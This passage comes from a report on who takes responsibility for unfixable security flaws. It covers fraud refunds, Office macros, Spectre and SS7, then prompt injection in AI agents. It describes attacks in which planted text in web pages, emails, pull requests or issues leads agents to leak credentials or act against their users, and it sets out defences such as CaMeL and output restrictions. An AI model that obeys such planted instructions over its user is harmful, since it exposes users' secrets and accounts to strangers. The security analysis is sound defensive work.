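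Refunds became mandatory on 7 October 2024, eight years after the complaint. The sending bank must normally refund an eligible victim within five business days, and the receiving bank then pays half of the refund. The regulator had first proposed a limit of £415,000 per claim but cut it to £85,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The lower limit still covers more than 99 per cent of claims.

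#### First results

In the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money in claims that met the rules, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The share across all such scams is lower because the rules exclude, among other things, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Frontier Economics found that this broader share rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

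Monthly losses to these scams through the fast payment system were also about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. To link the fall to the rule, it relied on interviews and on the fact that losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates. That pattern is consistent with the rule reducing losses, but firms with unusually high rates in one year often improve in the next anyway.

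Some of the fraud probably moved to international transfers, which the rules don't cover, much as card fraud had moved earlier. Scams using these transfers grew by about £39 million a year. Frontier's main estimate is a net benefit from the policy of £17 million to £29 million a year. If the policy caused all of the growth in international scams, and if slow scams that victims haven't yet noticed fell as much as the others, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. In that case, the argument for the rule depends more on who should bear the loss than on how much fraud it prevents.

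The trade body's figures differ again. According to Computer Weekly's account of UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), this kind of fraud rose 19 per cent in 2025, to £576 million. But UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, so its 2025 total includes investment scams that began before the new rule. The total also includes payments that the rule does not cover.

Opponents had predicted that refunds would make customers reckless. The regulator sees no sign of this, and banks rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had been careless. But only 24 per cent of consumers know about the policy, so the prediction hasn't been tested much.

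About two-thirds of these scams begin on social media, according to Computer Weekly, yet the refund rule does not require the platforms to pay anything. Some of Frontier's interviewees objected that this leaves out companies that could do more to stop the fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes to the policy in December 2026 and to publish data on which platforms criminals use, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

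### Macros in Office documents

A *macro* is a small program inside a document. Microsoft Office would run a macro whether an accountant wrote it to collect sales figures from twelve spreadsheets or a criminal wrote it to install spyware. Microsoft could not patch this because the feature was meant to run programs inside documents.

The danger of Office macros was well known by March 1999, when the Melissa virus spread through Word documents and mailed itself to people in its victims' address books. For most of the next two decades, Microsoft warned users and let them decide whether to run macros. Office showed a notification bar with a button for enabling the macro. Sophos' *Microsoft turns off the Office security it just turned on* described how criminals wrote documents that told the reader to press the button, often with an arrow pointing to it. The person who pressed it then looked like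 the cause of the infection. Microsoft later gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from outside their network, but administrators had to know about it and switch it on.

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced in *Helping users stay safe* (Kellie_msft, 2022) that Office would block macros from the internet by default. Its stated reason, quoted by Thurrott, was that users could still enable macros "by clicking a button" despite the warning, which had been true for years. Microsoft withdrew the change in early July, citing user feedback, and resumed the rollout on 20 July with clearer instructions for files on shared drives. The block took effect from 27 July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*.

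#### Why Microsoft waited

Microsoft has not fully explained the delay, but its retreat in July is good evidence that the prospect of complaints was one reason. Security experts had wanted the change for years, Microsoft had given several months' notice, and customers could still allow the macros they needed. Microsoft still paused the change for a few weeks because of complaints. The complaints would probably have been worse in 1999 or 2009, when more offices relied on old macros and the public was less concerned about attacks.

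The costs also fell unevenly. A company would blame Microsoft if a default setting broke its payroll spreadsheet, but if a macro infected the company, it would pay for the damage itself and perhaps reprimand the employee who had clicked. No rule like the one for card terminals made Microsoft pay for infections that a safer default could have prevented.

Warnings and optional settings made it easier for Microsoft to defend waiting, because it could truthfully say that customers could already protect themselves. It is less clear why Microsoft finally changed the default. In its announcement, it mentioned stolen identities, lost data and remote access by attackers, none of which was new in 2022. By then Microsoft could update most copies of Office over the internet, which let it change the default for many customers and then quickly reverse the change.

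A company that needs macros can still allow them from sources it trusts, but someone now has to choose that risk deliberately. Previously, anyone in the office could accept it with one click.

### Spectre and Meltdown

While a modern processor waits for the result of a condition, it saves time by running the instructions that will probably come next. If those turn out to be the wrong instructions, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of attacks that measure those traces to work out data that a program should not be able to read, such as another program's passwords.

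The processors were working as intended, and their designers had not treated the traces as a danger. Nobody could recall every affected chip, because most of the world's computers had one. Switching off the guessing would have made the processors far slower. The CERT Coordination Center first advised replacing the processor, then changed its advice to installing updates.

Those updates mitigate the flaws by separating programs more strictly or preventing the processor from guessing at particular points. They slow computers somewhat, especially older machines and some kinds of work. Chipmakers built protection against Meltdown into later processors, but Spectre covers a broader type of behaviour, and operating systems and browsers still carry defences against it. Researchers have kept finding flaws related to both. A District of Oregon ruling lists Foreshadow, ZombieLoad and CacheOut among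 others, and records Intel customers' argument that more would follow until Intel changed the hardware.

#### Seven months of secrecy

Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the chipmakers in June 2017. The public learned of them on 3 January 2018, well after the team's usual ninety-day disclosure deadline. The companies had planned to publish on 9 January, but journalists and outside programmers had begun to work out what unusual changes to operating systems were for. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US government security officials before the news came out.

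The long embargo had a good justification, since makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services had to prepare changes that depended on each other. But Intel kept selling affected processors during the embargo, which became a central complaint in court.

#### What the courts decided

Intel's customers blamed the company from the start. They sued in 2018, claiming that Intel concealed defects in its processors and that the updates slowed their computers. Intel told a journalist that the problem affected the whole industry. The customers lost the case after more than five years.

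The main question in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023) was whether Intel had to disclose the flaws to buyers. As the court applied California law, a seller must disclose a defect only if the missing fact matters to buyers, the defect is central to what the product does, and at least one further condition holds. The judges accepted that security might well matter to buyers, but they found that the defect was not central, because the processors had never stopped working as the "brain" of the computer.

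The customers also argued that Intel had acted unfairly, so the court had to weigh the usefulness of Intel's conduct against the harm. The judges held that updates that gave at least partial protection were useful, and that the customers had not plausibly shown that the lost speed outweighed this benefit. They cited a 2020 ruling in favour of AMD, another chipmaker, in which the court gave little weight to the theoretical risk of a flaw that no attacker had yet exploited.

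Inside Privacy's *Court dismisses class claims related to cyber vulnerability embargo* pointed out that a win for the customers could have made embargoes legally riskier for vendors. The ruling removed that risk in this case but left buyers without compensation. Its reach is limited because the Ninth Circuit marked it as non-precedential, and because both it and the AMD ruling relied on the absence of actual attacks. Customers who could point to stolen money would have a stronger argument about harm, but would still have to show that the defect was central to the product.

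Apple won a comparable case two months earlier. *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Suit Against Apple For IDevices' Defects, Slowdown* (Mealey's, 2023) reported that the plaintiffs had accused the company of concealing how much its security updates slowed down iPhones and other devices. The chipmakers and software vendors thus made what repairs were possible, and users were left with slower devices.

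### The telephone signalling system SS7

Telephone networks exchange messages to connect calls, deliver texts and locate travelling customers. Many still do this with Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which engineers designed in the 1970s and 1980s for a fairly small group of telephone companies that trusted each other. A company that receives an SS7 message can't reliably tell whether the sender has a legitimate reason to send it. Thousands of companies now have some form of access to SS7, and some of them rent that access to others.

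In December 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed at a conference in Berlin that outsiders could use the system to locate a phone. In 2014 he and another researcher, Karsten Nohl, gave separate talks showing that attackers could also intercept calls and texts. In 2017 the German carrier O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had intercepted the codes that banks texted to customers and had taken money from their accounts.

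A single carrier can't repair SS7, because its systems must be able to process messages from every foreign network its customers might visit. Newer mobile networks use other protocols, but carriers keep SS7 for older equipment and roaming, and its replacement in 4G networks has some of the same weaknesses. Carriers can filter out suspicious messages, and the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, publishes guidelines on this for its members.

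Carriers have mostly treated the problem as other operators' failure to keep the wrong people out. They are partly right, which is why Ofcom, the British communications regulator, banned carriers in April 2025 from leasing out *global titles*, the network addresses that a company needs to send SS7 messages. The ban applied to new leases at once and to most existing ones from April 2026. It makes British numbers harder to misuse, but an attacker can still look for a carrier in another country.

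In March 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission asked carriers how they were protecting SS7 and its 4G successor, but the request did not require them to protect anyone.

Responsibility therefore remains divided eighteen years after Engel's talk. If thieves use an intercepted code to empty a British account, the payment is unauthorised and the bank will usually have to refund it, even though the carrier delivered the text to the wrong person. The bank can at least stop sending codes by text. A bank refund can't make up for having one's location tracked through SS7, and people who are tracked will rarely find out.

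### Four endings and their conditions

The five cases ended in four ways, if SS7 can be said to have ended at all:

- *Liability shift.* Copied cards and tricked bank customers both led to one. Some authority could bind everyone involved: the card networks through contracts, and the regulator through law. Each loss was also a sum of money in a recorded payment, so it was possible to say who should have stopped it. And the newly liable party had something useful to do, whether buying a terminal or looking for criminals among its own customers.
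- *Safer default.* Microsoft alone controlled the settings of a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It could block the dangerous use of macros (files from strangers) while leaving most of the useful ones.
- *Permanent mitigation.* Chipmakers could not remove the guessing without giving up most of its benefit, but software could block many of the attacks at a bearable cost. Buyers had no proven thefts to show a court, so nobody forced a more expensive solution.
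- *No owner.* SS7 belongs to carriers in nearly every country, with no common regulator. One that spends money on filtering can protect its own customers, but it can't close the system to attackers.

The outcome of a case can change. In 2016 British bank transfers somewhat resembled SS7, with many companies involved and little reward for any that acted alone. The voluntary code and then the refund rule followed because one regulator had authority over all the banks and kept revisiting the issue as the statistics improved. No single regulator has that authority over telephone networks, although Ofcom's ban suggests that national regulators may take on parts of the problem.

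The severity of a flaw explains less than one might expect about who took responsibility for it. Spectre affected far more devices than macros did but produced no comparable record of damage. Macros caused infections for more than twenty years before Microsoft changed the default setting. The size of the loss seems to matter mainly when the people who bear it can change the rules. British banks bore the losses from copied cards, and their card networks wrote the liability shift. Victims of transfer scams bore their own losses, and they needed the consumer group Which? to bring the complaint and the regulator to act on it.

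With only five cases, other explanations could fit equally well. The cases also differ in age and country, and two come from British banking, which has an unusually active regulator.

### Whether blaming the user is only an early stage

Macros and bank transfers suggest a comforting pattern in which people first blame the user who clicked or paid, the losses continue, and responsibility eventually moves to a company that can reduce them. If this pattern holds, blaming the users of a new technology is only an early stage.

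By contrast, responsibility for fraud on British payment cards shifted toward customers as the cards became more secure. Before chip and PIN, banks generally refunded victims, because it was well known that thieves could copy a card's magnetic stripe and forge a signature. Afterward, according to Murdoch, banks took the position that if a thief had used the chip and the PIN, the customer must have been careless and should bear the loss.

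The banks' inference was unsound. Murdoch and his colleagues showed on national television in February 2010 that a criminal could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN, and the bank would still record the PIN as correct. Thieves could also learn a PIN by watching or filming a customer who had taken reasonable care.

The number of people who lost money this way is uncertain. Murdoch says the industry kept no statistics, and cites a consumer association's survey in which 20 per cent of fraud victims did not get their money back. The survey doesn't show how many of those victims had really been careless. Murdoch had also helped to discover the attack and was a critic of the banks. Hayashi found that American debit cardholders also bore losses from in-person fraud, and that these losses rose over the decade to 2021, reaching 2.5 cents per $100 on the signature networks, although neither the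 law nor the networks' rules had changed. She suggests that customers may have become more negligent or banks stricter about refunds.

The new system put the blame for fraud back on customers, because a correct PIN looked like proof that they had either made the payment or given the PIN away, while a forged signature had proved little. It did improve security, but it also made the remaining frauds harder for victims to explain.

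How users are treated therefore depends on the refund rules as well as the age of the technology. Britain's rules for bank transfers also let banks refuse to refund careless customers, but they define the care a customer must take and exempt vulnerable people from that test. Banks have rarely refused refunds on these grounds. An AI agent that asks its user to approve every purchase will create a record much like that of a correct PIN, even when planted text has misled the agent about what it is buying. Without rules like Britain's, the company that runs the agent could treat that approval as proof that the user was at fault.

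## What vendors mean when they call an agent flaw unpatchable

Office stores macros separately from a document's text, so Microsoft could block the macros and still show the text. The vendor of an AI agent can't do the same with a web page, because instructions planted there reach the language model in the same form as everything else on the page. Vendors therefore have a sound technical reason to say they can't remove prompt injection, but some have given similar answers about flaws they could have repaired.

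### Why prompt injection resists repair

When an agent summarises the pancake recipe from the earlier example, the hidden request for the word "marmalade" passes through three steps:

1. *Joining the text.* The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page into one sequence. It may add markers to show where each part begins.
2. *Predicting.* The model processes the sequence as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the earlier ones. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.
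3. *Acting.* If the result has the form of a tool command, such as a command to send a mail, the software carries it out.

The second step doesn't check who wrote a token. Vendors train their models to give the user's request more weight than text inside a web page, and the markers help with that. But training produces only a tendency, because the markers are also tokens that affect the prediction, and persuasive text on the page can outweigh them.

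Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for a book by title, and a careless developer has the site paste whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the usual language for databases. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a title can change what the command does. The remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the site sends the command with a blank where the title belongs. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a title to look for, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

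David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. Developers can try to detect planted instructions, train the model to ignore them or label outside text as data. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he describes language models as "inherently confusable".

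He writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He bases this on how current models work, so a different kind of model could prove him wrong. But people with other interests agree that the problem is unsolved today. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI.

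The history of SQL injection also suggests that a complete remedy doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after they were first described, and David C credits safer defaults to a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

### Four claims in one word

A vendor that calls a flaw unpatchable, or declines to patch it, may be making any of four claims:

- *No known fix exists in the model.* The vendor would remove the behaviour if it knew how.
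- *The behaviour is intended.* The product did what its designers meant it to do, so there is nothing to repair.
- *A fix would cost too much usefulness.* The vendor knows how to prevent the harm but would have to remove something its customers want.
- *The repair is someone else's job.* A developer, deployer or user further down the chain should make the change.

Describing the harm instead of the flaw helps tell these claims apart and gives each its own test. If someone reports that "the agent is open to prompt injection," the vendor can reply that every agent is. Reporting that "a stranger can make the agent publish our passwords" raises the question of what change, anywhere in the product, would stop that.

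| Claim | Question to ask | When the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| No known fix | Has any change stopped this harm when the attacker knew about the change? | One has, even if it lies outside the model |
| Intended behaviour | Does the documentation describe the result as correct when a stranger causes it? | It covers only what the user chooses to do |
| Too costly | Which tasks would stop working, and who needs them? | Few people do, and they could opt out of a safer default |
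| Someone else's job | Who controls the part that has to change, and can they see the danger? | They can't see it or can't change it |

More than one claim can be true of the same flaw. Office macros were an intended feature, and blocking them had drawbacks, but Microsoft could never have said that no fix was known. With Spectre, the main obstacle was that the fixes slowed computers down.

### The Model Context Protocol

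Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools such as calendars and databases. A program called a server provides each tool. In the protocol's *stdio* mode, the agent's software starts the server on the same computer by running a command from the software's settings. Anyone who can edit those settings can therefore choose what the computer runs.

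In April 2026 the security company OX Security described this as a critical flaw in the protocol's design. Its report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, said that some products let outsiders change the command, and that OX's researchers had run their own commands on six live services. The 200,000 in the title is the company's upper estimate of vulnerable installations. OX found just over 7,000 servers open to the public internet. The company sells security software, and in the same report it announced new features for detecting this problem.

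OX asked Anthropic to change the protocol, and Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic said nothing else on the record. According to OX, Anthropic's fuller position is that stdio is a secure default and that developers must check what they feed into it.

Model Context Protocol's own *Security Policy* similarly explains that stdio can't protect the client and server from each other, because a malicious server can already run any code it likes once someone has started it. It adds that stdio "is not a sandbox" (a closed space in which a program can do little damage). Deployers who want a sandbox have to build it themselves.

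#### Could Anthropic have changed it?

OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the maker of a competing tool, lists:

1. Start servers only from a fixed description of each one, instead of from any command.
2. Block dangerous commands by default.
3. Make developers switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before a command can include changeable parts.
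4. Require marketplaces for MCP servers to check who made each one.

So the claim that no fix is known doesn't apply here, although some of these fixes are weaker than others. OX's research gives a reason to doubt the second fix. Two products, Flowise and Upsonic, already allowed only approved commands, but OX got past both because some approved commands can start others. This supports the best technical argument for Anthropic's position, summarised by VentureBeat, that filtering commands in stdio would either break it or move the attack one layer down.

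The argument is weaker against the third proposal, which would not affect ordinary fixed commands. Some developers would switch on dangerous mode out of habit, as office workers did when they clicked the button to enable macros. But the risky setting would no longer be the default, and counting the tools that need it would show how disruptive the change would be.

Vendors can reasonably call the behaviour intended when someone knowingly connects a tool to their own agent, but not in the case of Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that instructions planted in a web page could change Windsurf's settings and run a command without any action by the user. Other editors required at least one click first, so their vendors didn't count the behaviour as a vulnerability. OX objected that users might approve the change without knowing what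 it contained.

Of OX's four groups of attacks, only the one against Windsurf relied on prompt injection. In the other three, a person typed or sent a command and the product ran it, with no need to mislead a language model. The difficulty of separating instructions from data in a model therefore doesn't excuse those flaws.

#### Passing the repair along

OX lists more than a dozen projects whose makers treated its findings as expected behaviour, including tools from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. The makers gave one of three reasons: the product was supposed to run code, developers who built on it were responsible for security, or the code ran in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but points out that attackers can still use the computing power for themselves.

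LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, said that application authors should check input from untrusted sources. An application's author is often best placed to know whether strangers should be able to change its settings. Some can make the necessary changes, and LiteLLM and DocsGPT both released fixes, but Upsonic only added a warning.

But OX had to make more than 30 separate disclosures, and the developers of products it didn't examine may never have heard of the problem. A safer default in Anthropic's official software would have reached many of those developers when they next updated it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes OX's researchers as saying that "developers are not security engineers." Flowise's failed filter shows that even a developer who tries to fix the problem may not succeed.

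Anthropic therefore refuses to make the repair because it says the behaviour is intended and the repair belongs to others. Both claims are defensible for tools that people run for themselves, but neither shows that Anthropic couldn't have offered a safer default. After OX's first report, the company changed its documentation to recommend caution with stdio. US government guidance from May and June 2026 also treats stdio as a structural risk, according to Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in*.

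### Three coding agents and three small bounties

The other dispute of that month did depend on prompt injection. Many software projects on GitHub use agents to review proposed changes (pull requests) or deal with problem reports (issues), and strangers can often submit both. On 15 April, the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which showed that text in a pull request or issue could make agents from three companies reveal a project's credentials, the secret keys that give access to its accounts. Two researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped him (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

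| Agent | Bounty | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it after Guan sent more evidence |

All three companies eventually accepted the report, and none claimed that the agent was supposed to publish credentials. But Guan's account mentions no CVE ID or public advisory for any of the three flaws, so the payments are not evidence that the companies accepted a duty to warn.

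Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The instructions in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* also limit it to trusted pull requests and recommend a setting that requires a project's maintainer to approve outside contributors before the tool runs. Anthropic is thus claiming both that the tool is not intended for untrusted pull requests and that someone else is responsible for the repair.

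The limit is awkward because a security review is most valuable for code from people the project has no reason to trust. A maintainer can at least act on the advice, because the attacker planted the text in the pull request's title, where a careful person could see it. GitHub also withholds credentials by default when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so some projects were never exposed to this attack.

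Copilot users had less chance of protecting themselves. The attacker hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a user who read the issue before assigning it to the agent would have seen only a harmless request. By the test for the fourth claim, GitHub couldn't reasonably leave this fix to its users.

GitHub described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation", but apparently didn't mean that no fix was possible, since it said in the same reply that it was looking for ways to restrict the agent's access further. The limitation was in the environment where the agent ran, which GitHub controls. The company may have had good reasons to delay the work, but they would have to do with cost or priority.

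Guan thinks the agents' exposure to untrusted text is unavoidable, since an agent that handles issues has to read them. He would give each agent only the tools and credentials its task requires. An agent that summarises issues doesn't need permission to change the project. He considers Anthropic's fix inadequate because an attacker could get the same information without the blocked command. A list of permitted tools would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it would restrict agents that need to run a wide range of programs to test code.

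### How well defences hold

#### Training and filtering

A defence can score well against a fixed collection of attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Against most defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the creators had reported rates close to zero. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from misusing a chatbot rather than to protect agents, but the same problem with testing applies to both.

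Filters that look for planted instructions also work poorly when the instructions resemble ordinary work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that researchers had reported in 2025. The email discussed a company restructuring and mixed routine requests with one to send an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says filters usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

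Vendors can instead look for new attacks and train the model to resist them. OpenAI built an automated attacker for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts text to plant where the agent will read it, tests the text in a simulation, and revises it based on the agent's response before trying again. In one demonstration, it wrote an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

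OpenAI then trained the agent on such attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users. OpenAI still concedes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams against people. It gives no success rates before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

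In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its own adaptive attacker succeeded about 1 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser, and called this a meaningful risk. A low rate can still matter because one web page may reach many agents. If planted text works once in a hundred readings, and a hundred agents read it independently, the chance that at least one follows it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. By contrast, a correct parameterised query keeps the chance of SQL injection at zero however many people try.

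Results from the second half of 2026 don't suggest that training has closed the gap. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, and one method was poisoning the memory an agent keeps for later use.

In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, so its size is a poor measure of how well it prepares an agent for a new one. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. That is a better sign than a high attack count, but it doesn't show how many strategies remain undiscovered.

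#### Limits outside the model

Other defences use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, much as a company limits what its human staff can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company's systems cap the refund amount, whatever the worker believes.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination of agent features the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, find the user's secrets and send them to the stranger. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. Willison (2026) considers the ability to send information out by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

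OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to many ChatGPT users in June 2026, does this by limiting the requests that ChatGPT can make to outside servers. Willison approved of it because the limits don't depend on another language model, which an attacker could also mislead. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at higher risk and had "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility". It is optional for everyone else. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

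A milder safeguard, Safe Url, checks whether a link would send a third party something the agent learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either blocks the link or shows the user the information and asks permission to send it. OpenAI says this prevents only quiet leaks through the web address itself and doesn't make the page trustworthy.

David C recommends a broader rule, which Willison worked out with Baibhav Bista: when a model handles text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads mail from strangers would then lose access to any tool that a stranger shouldn't control. The rule can be hard to apply, since an assistant that reads a customer's complaint and then looks up their order would need to divide the work between separate parts.

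*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known design that divides the work this way. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the client whose address is in yesterday's meeting notes.

1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and sends the report.
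2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no tools, so text planted in the notes can't make it take any action.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before sending anything, it checks a fixed policy, such as a rule that reports may go only to existing clients.

Planted text might still make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program, and the policy can stop the report from going to a stranger. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence.

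Losing seven percentage points is a moderate drawback, but the design has others. Someone has to write the policies, and if a policy often asks for permission, users will learn to click without reading. The design also works best when the first model can plan the task before the outside text is read, and it can plan little in advance for a request such as "do whatever this email asks."

Containment can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. GitHub had protected Copilot in three ways outside the model: it removed credentials from part of the agent's environment, scanned the agent's changes for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three. Unlike the model's basic susceptibility, these are gaps that programmers know how to close.

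### Where the claim holds

Vendors are largely right that the flaw can't be patched in the model itself. No current method guarantees that a general-purpose language model will ignore planted instructions, and the strongest evidence for this comes from attackers who adapt to the defenses. An update can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. It may even stop a particular attack completely, unless someone finds a rewording that works.

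An agent flaw that a vendor calls unpatchable can often be patched in the product. The best evidence is *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which searched the records of 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI software for those that an attacker could exploit only through a language model. It found 41, all with patches in the products' code. In 20 of them, the product ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written. A developer can repair such a flaw by restricting what the product will run, even if the model remains just as easy to mislead.

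This doesn't show that most agent flaws are repairable, because a flaw that a vendor dismisses as expected behaviour may never enter the databases that Ma and colleagues searched. The repairs can also be difficult. When the researchers had AI coding agents fix the flaws, the agents did worse than on conventional flaws. On average, 72.3 per cent of their patches passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the product still worked, but not both. A patch that blocks an attack by breaking the product shows the same trade-off between security and function, which developers can measure with these tests.

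Distinguishing weaknesses from vulnerabilities resolves much of the confusion. Prompt injection is a weakness that nobody knows how to remove from language models. If a stranger can make an agent publish a company's credentials, that is a vulnerability in one product, and the company that runs the product can usually remove it by taking away the agent's access to the credentials, the stranger's access to the agent, or the agent's ability to publish. OpenAI describes patching particular exploits against Atlas, but it expects prompt injection itself to persist.

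Companies can easily go from saying that no one can catch every injection to drawing a conclusion about who is responsible. Mick McNeil, the chief of Deliverance AI, said in December 2026 that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," and the company holds that banks remain accountable when its agents fail (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). McNeil's statement is true, but it doesn't settle who should limit the damage. A bank can choose which accounts an agent may access, but limiting the damage may also require changing how the agent handles credentials, which only the vendor may be able to do.

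Some harms do remain unpatchable for the whole product. An assistant that answers strangers' emails using its owner's private files needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so removing one would remove much of the reason to use it. Other harms don't require tools. David C describes a recruitment system in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Blocking outside connections would not help, because the harm is the false recommendation itself. The employer can have a person read the CVs or decide not to use a language model, which David C advises may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

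## How agent flaws are reported and numbered today

An employer can judge whether a language model should read CVs only if someone has explained what an instruction hidden in a CV can do. That requires a vendor to accept a report of the flaw and someone to publish it in a form others can cite. Most AI vendors now accept security reports of some kind, but few say in advance whether they treat prompt injection as a security flaw.

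### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They took the companies from lists by the research firm Gartner and searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They recorded which AI flaws each policy accepted or excluded.

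They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. About 40 per cent paid for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. The policies of 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make the models themselves, 48 per cent mentioned them.

By the threshold of one half, accepting security reports was therefore common practice among AI vendors by 2025. Only ten policies listed prompt injection as a flaw the company wanted to hear about, so accepting reports about agents in particular was not common. More companies would probably accept such a report, because 115 had a reporting channel but no policy on AI. One of these was Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent and had already fixed a flaw that attackers could exploit through prompt injection. But someone who finds a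 flaw in an agent from one of these companies can't know beforehand how the company will respond.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its maker's rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

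Whether a vendor accepts a flaw can therefore depend on how the finder describes it. If planted text makes an agent reveal another customer's files, the finder could report it as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data, and no policy excluded the latter.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and four that the risk was low. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaw, including OpenAI, which wrote that such problems "cannot be fixed directly". These reasons cover all kinds of AI flaws, so they don't show why the four vendors that excluded prompt injection did so.

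Some of the reasons for excluding jailbreaks apply less well to prompt injections. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", but in a prompt injection the attacker is usually a stranger and the user is the victim.

Vendors sometimes accept reports of flaws that their bounty programmes exclude. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, had a separate channel for AI problems that paid nothing. This meets the duty to accept reports, but gives finders less reason to look for flaws.

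### How quickly the policies changed

Piao and colleagues also used archived copies of the policies to date 205 changes at 46 vendors.

| Period | Vendors that changed their terms on AI | What changed |
|---|---|---|
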